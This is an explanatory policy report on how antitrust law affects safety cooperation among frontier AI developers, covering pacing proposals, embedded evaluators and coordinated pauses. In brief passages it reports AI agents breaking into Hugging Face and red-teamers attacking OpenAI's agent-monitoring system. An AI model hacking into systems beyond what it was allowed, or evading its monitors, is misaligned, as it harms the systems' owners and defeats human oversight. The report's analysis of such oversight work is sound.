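Antitrust law lets competing developers talk to each other and probably lets them share technical warnings. It is much stricter about agreements that limit what they sell or when they sell it, and a good safety reason may not be a defence.

### How American law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay its model does not violate it.

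Courts treat some agreements, usually those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend it by arguing that it benefited the public.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

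Under this rule, a safety benefit does not automatically count in an agreement's favor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument. They would do better to argue that a safer model is a better product, which is easier to argue for an agreement to repair a filter than for an agreement to delay a release.

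Exchanging information can violate Section 1 even if the companies never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged a customer. The Supreme Court held this illegal because sellers who knew a rival's price had less reason to bid low, which kept prices from falling. Courts now usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges. They look at how sensitive and recent the information is, whether it identifies individual companies and how few companies dominate the market. Sharing launch dates could raise the same concern, because if Marlow knew that Tern's next model was six months away, it would have less reason to hurry or to cut its prices.

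Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to be more cautious than the officials who enforce the law.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If that is an agreement's object, it resembles a *per se* violation, because the authority doesn't have to prove any effect. The article expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. Unlike in American law, however, companies can in principle justify any restriction if the agreement improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide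 turnover.

The European Commission's horizontal guidelines, revised in 2023, explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. Sharing plans for future prices or output can count as a restriction by object. A common technical standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) might not meet the first condition, since only members are entitled to join its working groups. Failing to meet it would not make the FMF's guidance illegal, but the Commission would have to examine the guidance's effects.

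In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers were allowed to develop the technology together, but they broke antitrust law by agreeing not to clean exhaust more thoroughly than emissions rules required, although they could have done so. AI developers who adopt a common safety test should therefore leave each other free to exceed it.

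An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so a developer that sells in Europe has to satisfy both systems.

### Four agreements between Marlow and Tern

Suppose the two hypothetical companies from earlier sections consider four agreements, each riskier than the last.

**Sharing a weakness.** Tern sends Marlow a jailbreak that defeats both companies' filters. The legal risk is low, because the information is technical and helps both companies make their products safer. The risk would rise if Tern added that it was delaying its launch until March to fix the flaw, because Marlow could then plan around that date. An agreement to hide the flaw from customers would be worse, because it would stop the companies from competing on safety.

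If two companies agree to run the same virology test but decide separately what to do with the results, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and comparable scores could help customers choose. The legal analysis would change if the companies promised to publish no other safety results, designed the test around their own models, or made it too expensive for a small developer to run. If they exchanged detailed scores for unreleased models, each company would also learn how good the other's next product was.

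If two companies agree on a minimum test result, neither may release a model that fails the test. Each gives up part of its own decision about whether to release a model, and the rule may keep other companies out of the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 new members to vote down a competing plastic product, which they said was a fire hazard. A jury found a violation, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

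Marlow and Tern would face less antitrust risk if independent experts set the minimum on published evidence, outsiders could appeal, and a company that failed could still launch and explain why. The risk would be much greater if they persuaded others to boycott developers that failed. This matters for the FMF because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI companies. A joint refusal to host models that had failed the forum's test could put a small developer out of business.

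If two rival developers agree that neither will launch a model for three months, they restrict output, and a court could treat the agreement as illegal *per se*. Even Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for more cooperation, acknowledges this risk. It describes companies that want to give the US government more than 30 days to examine their models before release, but don't want to wait while their rivals launch. An agreement to delay together might be illegal.

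In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting a violation. An agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous model would instead be meant to protect the public, but a court would have to decide whether that was its real purpose.

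The answer is different if the companies have no agreement. In the earlier example, Marlow's executive lawfully chose a ten-day delay on her own after receiving a rival's warning. The answer also changes if a statute or a valid government order requires the delay. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. A promise made at the White House, as in the September 2026 accord, would not by itself protect a joint delay either.

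### Existing protections

American law has several protections for cooperation between competitors, most of them older than frontier AI.

| Protection | What it gives companies | Main gap for AI safety | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy statement on cyber threat information** (2014) | Assurance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise concerns | Binds neither private plaintiffs nor states | Still cited by officials |
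| **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act** (2015) | An antitrust exemption for sharing threat information and defences for cybersecurity purposes | Doesn't clearly cover biological misuse or loss of control | Due to expire on 11 December |
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** (1984, since extended) | The rule of reason for joint research, and ordinary instead of triple damages for ventures that notify the government | Reduces liability without removing it | In force, with no expiry date |
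| **Competitor collaboration guidelines** (2000) | An explanation of how the agencies judged joint projects | Not written for AI | Withdrawn in December 2024; the agencies have asked for comments on a replacement |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement concerned technical details such as the traces an attack leaves. The statement fits Tern's warning well but offers little support for agreeing on a minimum test result or a joint delay. Companies remained unsure even about sharing information on cyber threats, and Congress passed the exemption a year later.

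Lawyers could argue that the 2015 Act already covers some jailbreaks, because its definition of a threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control. The argument is strongest when the jailbreak helps someone break into computers. It is weak for a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a biological virus, and weaker for information that an unreleased model has a dangerous new capability.

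The exemption is also unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It was first due to expire on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice since (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In February 2026 Congress renewed it to the end of September (Cybersecurity Dive), and later extended it to 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would keep it until 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

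Just Security argues that the research Act seldom helps, because urgent work on a new danger is too fast and informal for a contract and a government filing. That is true of two engineers who need to speak the same day, but it is less convincing for the FMF, whose members spent a year negotiating a written agreement. Joint work on a common test looks much like the research the Act protects. The Act also protects standards bodies, which are supposed to be open and balanced, but not the companies that take part in them.

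A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions, and either process can take months. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though courts may find the government's reasoning persuasive.

### The FMF's request and the officials' reply

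In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, not an exemption. He also wanted the government to say when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public.

In spoken remarks quoted by Just Security, he said that FMF members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. His remarks are the most specific public evidence that the law has restricted the forum's work. They also help explain the exchanges reported in April, in which members may have compared signs of distillation without agreeing on a joint response.

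In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the FMF by calling for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of a proposal to slow AI development. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied within days, without naming Anthropic. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Elsewhere he called the combination "moat-digging".

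The worry is that a large company can pay for an expensive safety test more easily than a small one, so a rule that requires the test protects the companies already in the market. An exemption could then let those protected companies coordinate. This is a serious objection to Marlow and Tern's minimum test result. It is a weak objection to Meserole's request for guidance, because guidance would not change the law and could help small developers, who have fewer lawyers. Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion, so his remarks are not FTC policy.

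The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, suggested in September that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November, most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts it had asked, so this is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

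The FTC has also opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). By that description, it is a consumer-protection inquiry and is not about cooperation through the FMF. But the law firm expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives. Because the FTC also enforces antitrust law, a company's lawyers may worry about any messages to rivals in those documents.

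### The bill before Congress

A bill before Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create an antitrust exemption for companies that share information in good faith about defined dangers, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, model theft and AI that escapes human control. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July alongside a matching House bill. Schiff's office named the FMF as one of the bodies through which companies could cooperate, and Google endorsed the bill.

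It would also permit Marlow and Tern's fourth agreement. Before delaying or limiting a model together, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department what danger concerned them and what they planned to do. They would not need its approval, and the public could not obtain the notice under freedom of information law.

The protection is limited. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Suppose Marlow is a month behind Tern when they agree to a joint delay. The delay gives Marlow time to catch up, and Marlow would have to persuade a court that this played almost no part in its decision. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement by showing that it would probably increase the overall danger, perhaps because a less careful developer would take the lead.

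An earlier version of the July bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed in June that companies notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith. The July bill gives the FTC no role and leaves that judgement to a court.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived the negotiations. The separate House and Senate bills went to the two judiciary committees in July. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again, under Democratic majorities in both chambers. Two House supporters of the legislation, George Whitesides and Nathaniel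 Moran, are to help lead a new caucus on AI safety, which may improve its chances.

### Whether antitrust is a real bar or an excuse

Hanley and Rao call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Two former enforcers think the companies don't need one. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, says existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, says antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. People in the industry also disagree about the need for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk.

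Legal scholars who study AI cooperation take the obstacle more seriously. Felstead argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, writing in 2021 mainly about European law, found tensions between competition law and several proposed kinds of cooperation and suggested ways to reduce them. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would probably not let ordinary employees at rival labs cooperate to any significant extent.

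Later events partly contradicted that prediction. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. Yet three months later all the FMF's members signed their sharing agreement, and that summer Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The lawyers evidently could approve cooperation that senior people wanted. The institute's main concern was that lawyers would prevent an engineer from calling her counterpart at another company. They may still do so, and an urgent warning may depend on such a call.

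Just Security's article makes the fullest case that antitrust law is a real obstacle to cooperation, and its authors advised the bill's sponsors. They report that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame limited cooperation on company lawyers' antitrust concerns. These employees know what their lawyers told them, but they may not know whether an executive welcomed the advice because it let the company keep a finding to itself. The authors accept that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

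Antitrust law is weakest as an excuse for inaction where a company could have acted alone. It did not stop Google or Meta from disclosing their models' breaches sooner, and it does not stop a developer from publishing a safety technique or strengthening its own release rules. Legal uncertainty is the main obstacle to sharing a jailbreak, and a clear statement from the antitrust agencies would remove much of that uncertainty. Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

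No careful lawyer could call a joint delay safe under present law, and a customer could still sue for triple damages even if the agencies issued guidance. Companies that want to delay together need an Act of Congress or a government order. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane's comment that companies can already talk about safety does not address that request, because an agreement to slow down goes well beyond talking.

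The FMF could test part of the dispute by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a joint response to distillation and on its members' exchange of jailbreaks. The review would take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but reasonable for procedures that the forum, which has existed since 2023, expects to use for years. A favourable letter would make it harder for a member's lawyers to block routine sharing. If the department refused, Congress would have much better evidence that the law needs changing than anonymous complaints about cautious lawyers.

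## Joint commitments on internal controls and on the pace of development

A joint commitment demands more of a company than receiving a shared jailbreak, which it can ignore. Each company promises to act in a certain way and expects its rivals to do the same. In autumn 2026, six companies made joint commitments on their internal controls. Several of their leaders also said development should slow down, but they have not agreed how.

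### The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The other two companies did not respond to requests for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said the discussions began in July, when Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

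Lehane gave no details of the joint work, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Almost everything public about the collaboration therefore comes from one of the three participants.

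None of these reports mentions the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and they name only three of its six members. The companies probably dealt with each other directly, although none has said so. Earlier that month, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would help build voluntary standards "with or without government support". That sounds more like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the same three companies are developing, than the FMF.

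### What the White House accord requires

Two weeks after Lehane's briefing, six companies, four of them FMF members, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In the one-page text, the companies commit to meet and "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company also promises four layers of control. CNA (2026) reported that the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. The table compares these promises with what a company must show to join the FMF.

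| Layer | What each signatory promises | Date | Closest FMF requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Published guidelines on assessing and reducing risk |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Evidence of safety reviews throughout a model's lifecycle |
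| **Outside auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Support for third-party evaluations |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the controls, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | None |

The accord prescribes more of a company's internal safety structure than the FMF does. The FMF asks for evidence of a review process and leaves its design to the company, while the accord specifies a team, an auditor and a committee of directors that both report to. A tester whose manager dismisses her findings would gain two other routes to the board, through the team or the auditor.

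How much this changes depends on the company. OpenAI already has a board committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic already sends its Risk Reports to its board. Meta's February 2025 framework gave its board no stated role, so Meta may need to change more. Unlike the FMF, the accord covers xAI.

The FMF's rule is stronger on one point, because the FMF admits only companies whose safety reviews may delay or suspend a deployment, whereas the accord's four layers include no power to delay anything. Suppose the auditor at Marlow, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, finds on Monday that a misuse alarm often fails, and the launch is on Thursday. Marlow must fix the alarm, but it could launch on Thursday and fix it the following month without clearly breaking the accord.

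### Who decides whether a company has complied

Each company's own directors will mostly judge its compliance. The White House expects the board committee to review it, with help from an auditor whom the company chooses and presumably pays. The accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six auditors could each apply a different standard. Agreeing on one method may be the most useful thing the signatories could do at their regular meetings.

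Government oversight is less definite. When he announced the accord, President Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The task force can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. But officials would need the auditor's findings to know whether the company's controls work, and the accord does not require companies to share those findings with the government.

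The accord carries no penalty for missing a date. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A company that falsely claimed to comply might still face legal trouble, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But the claim would have to be specific enough to prove false, and some experts interviewed by AP criticised the accord's language as vague.

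Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, has since welcomed it but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The accord states that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. OpenAI supports one bill that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators and another, still in preparation, that would let the commerce secretary have models tested before release. Either bill would give outsiders a say in whether a company's controls are good enough.

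### The calls to slow down

The accord does not address how fast companies may develop more capable models. Employees of AI companies had raised that question in a July open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier development. Their main concern was automated AI research, in which models do more and more of the work of building their successors. When no humans are involved, this is called recursive self-improvement.

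Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims and were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its harms. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that if pacing became necessary, governments would define the point at which automated research becomes severely risky. Companies that passed that point would then have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. The researchers also wanted any policy to avoid disadvantaging more careful developers.

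On 12 September Amodei took up the employees' theme in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so, rather than that training should end.

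His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Rivals quickly praised the essay. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis wrote that the direction was right but "the details need working through", and Elon Musk also expressed support. None of them accepted a specific limit on speed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch, and had made any slowdown depend on other companies and governments.

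### What Anthropic has slowed down so far

That objection weakened somewhat on 30 November, when Amodei published a second part. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to this and related safety work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

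Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People would have those two weeks to study the model before using it to help build the next one.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That was one of five rules he proposed:

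- Developers would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A highly capable new model would have to wait before it could help improve later ones.
- If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or use.

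The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests how much delay Anthropic will accept on its own. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so he considered six weeks a very substantial delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases show how much a rival can do while a company waits, though they are not evidence that Google was careless.

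Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some critics thought the proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). By contrast, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam asked who would oversee officials with the power to switch AI off, and argued that costly rules would protect the largest developers. President Trump has rejected any slowdown because he thinks it would let China get ahead.

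### What embedded evaluators may see, publish and stop

Both the accord and the pacing plans depend on outsiders who can tell whether a company keeps its commitments. An auditor under the accord might visit once a year and read what the company chooses to provide. Infobae reports that an embedded evaluator would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. The evaluator could question employees directly and would check how the company trains its models, whether it follows its stated practices, and what happened in any incident.

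Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Outsiders will have trouble checking that it follows this rule, because they can't tell whether a redacted passage was sensitive or just unfavourable.

The evaluators have no stated power to stop a training run or a release. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff, but those supervisors belong to an agency that can order the bank to change. Evaluators can only persuade the company's executives, or publish their findings and hope that customers, journalists or officials respond. Their position is similar to that of an internal safety team, except that their employer does not profit from the release.

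By early December both companies had partly carried out their pledges. Anthropic says it already works with evaluators who have access inside the company. The four outside organisations that OpenAI has agreed to admit, including METR, were starting work. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He is judging from outside, but Anthropic's treatment of a METR report in November showed that the motive he describes is real.

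METR wrote that report after Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. He also admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Because this work began before the pledge and is separate from the embedded evaluators, the evaluators may get better terms, though the same reasons for secrecy will apply to them.

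Shorter visits have already produced results. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks they had spent attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, according to METR (2026). Unlike a visitor, an embedded evaluator could check months later whether the company had fixed such weaknesses.

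Evaluators who work with several companies could also become an unofficial channel between safety teams. If METR's staff saw the same fault at OpenAI and at Anthropic, they would know that the companies shared it when neither company did, but confidentiality terms might forbid them to mention it. The companies could settle this in advance by allowing evaluators to report shared faults through the FMF without naming anyone. The evaluators would need good security, because an attacker could try to reach several developers through them. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys to public models, though it believed that no sensitive information was lost.

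### Measuring the pace

Companies cannot keep to a limit on the pace of development unless they agree on how to measure that pace. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time. It called on other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to measure the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the *n* tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) to the power of −1/*n*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time.

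The measure is useful because it is a single number, takes few resources to calculate, and tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power and better methods. An unusually steep fall would be a sign that progress had sped up, and it might appear before anyone had seen what the new model could do.

Comparing companies is harder, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Marlow's model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while the model of its rival Tern splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 13. Tern's model predicts the passage slightly better despite its higher perplexity. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to about 3.7 bits of uncertainty per token, or 740 bits for the passage, while a perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token, or 750 bits for the passage. To make their results comparable, developers would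 have to report bits per byte on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

A more basic weakness is that perplexity after pretraining does not reflect the effects of later training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained model into an agent that can work for hours, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because of their capabilities and inclinations. A company could make its agents far more capable over a year without changing the perplexity of its pretrained models.

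METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to determine whether Anthropic had obeyed a rule against going more than 1.5 times as fast as before.

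The estimate matters for Anthropic's policy because a dramatic speed-up would trigger the commitments that depend on competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stood, but the company still decides whether its own rule applies, however well informed outsiders are.

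### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, predates all of these essays. It describes what rival developers could do when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. The plan has five steps, illustrated here with the two hypothetical companies and invented numbers.

1. Test. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. The agreed limit for one test is two successful attacks on a simulated power company in 20 attempts. Marlow's new model succeeds in six.
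2. First pause. Marlow stops the work that could make the danger worse, such as further training on hacking tasks. Its work on medical questions continues.
3. Notice and collective pause. Marlow tells Tern and the other developers which capability it found and roughly what kind of training produced it. They stop related work, even if their own models have passed the test.
4. Investigation. Specialists find out whether the result is genuine, what caused it and which safeguards would contain it.
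5. Restart. A company resumes once it meets an agreed safety standard, for example when its filter has withstood a set period of expert attack.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, have one auditor test all their models, or pause because the law required it. They thought the idea promising but saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

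Something loosely like this scheme happened in July, when Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI announced its breach. But OpenAI had not asked anyone to pause, no other developer is known to have paused at the time, and each company decided on its own when to restart. Members could send the notice in the third step through the FMF's private channel, though they would have to commit to the pause separately.

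### Where a coordinated pause could fail

Proving that a company did something is much easier than proving that it did not. Tern can produce the records of one run to show that it trained a model, but to show that it trained nothing, it would have to account for all its computers, including any it rents abroad. An inspector who sees enough to be sure may also see Tern's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deals with agreements between countries, lists both this uneven burden of proof and the conflict between openness and security among the main difficulties.

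Embedded evaluators are the best available way to check what a company is doing. They could compare its schedule of computing jobs with its stated activities, and a frontier training run uses so many chips for so long that it would be hard to hide from them. Small experiments are easier to disguise, and so is the use of a finished model to write code for the next one, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent.

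Even a company that wants the pause to succeed may be tempted to cheat. Let *G* be what Tern gains by secretly continuing, *L* what it loses if someone finds out, and *p* the chance of that. If Tern keeps the gain either way, it does better to comply when *p* is at least *G*/*L*. With a gain of $200 million and a loss of $1 billion, a 20% chance of discovery is enough. If discovery costs Tern only $250 million in embarrassment, the chance must be at least 80%. A pause with no penalty, like the accord, would therefore need almost perfect inspection, but with moderate fines, ordinary inspection would be enough.

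Developers outside the group are a harder problem. Neither the FMF nor the accord includes every major American developer, and no Chinese developer belongs to either. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a three-month pause could use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and a second pause could use up most of the rest. He proposes lengthening the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, ending remote access from China to data centres, and acting against distillation. If those measures worked, American companies could pause for longer and still stay ahead. The measures would not make Chinese developers more careful, which is why his plan ends with negotiations between governments.

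Unequal leads also cause problems within the group. Suppose Tern is three months ahead of Marlow, and its model is the first to fail a test. If only companies whose models have failed must stop, Marlow keeps working and catches up, which gives Tern a reason to test less thoroughly. If everyone must stop, Tern keeps its lead, but Marlow has to stop because of a danger it did not create. Marlow might also prolong the investigation if the pause leaves it free to improve in other ways.

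A single auditor would reduce these temptations, because Tern could no longer choose an easy test and Marlow could not decide how long the investigation lasted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment and gave METR more access and editorial independence than outside evaluators had had before, but none of them agreed to stop anything because of the result. The approach of Fist and colleagues would also reduce the losses from a pause, since staff would move to safety work or to improving existing products instead of sitting idle.

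Anthropic's two promises to delay a highly capable model don't replace a coordinated pause, because neither applies in a close race with one careless rival. A coordinated pause is meant for that situation, and if American developers are as close to each other as Amodei says, a close race is normal.

A short pause would be the easiest to try. A company could announce that it would suspend related training for 14 days, the length of Anthropic's trial wait, whenever an independent assessor found a specified danger at any frontier developer. Rivals could make the same promise, but each would have to decide separately, because a court might treat matching promises that followed private talks as an agreement. Two weeks would set the company back little even if nobody else paused, and would give its safety team enough time to run the assessor's test on its own model.
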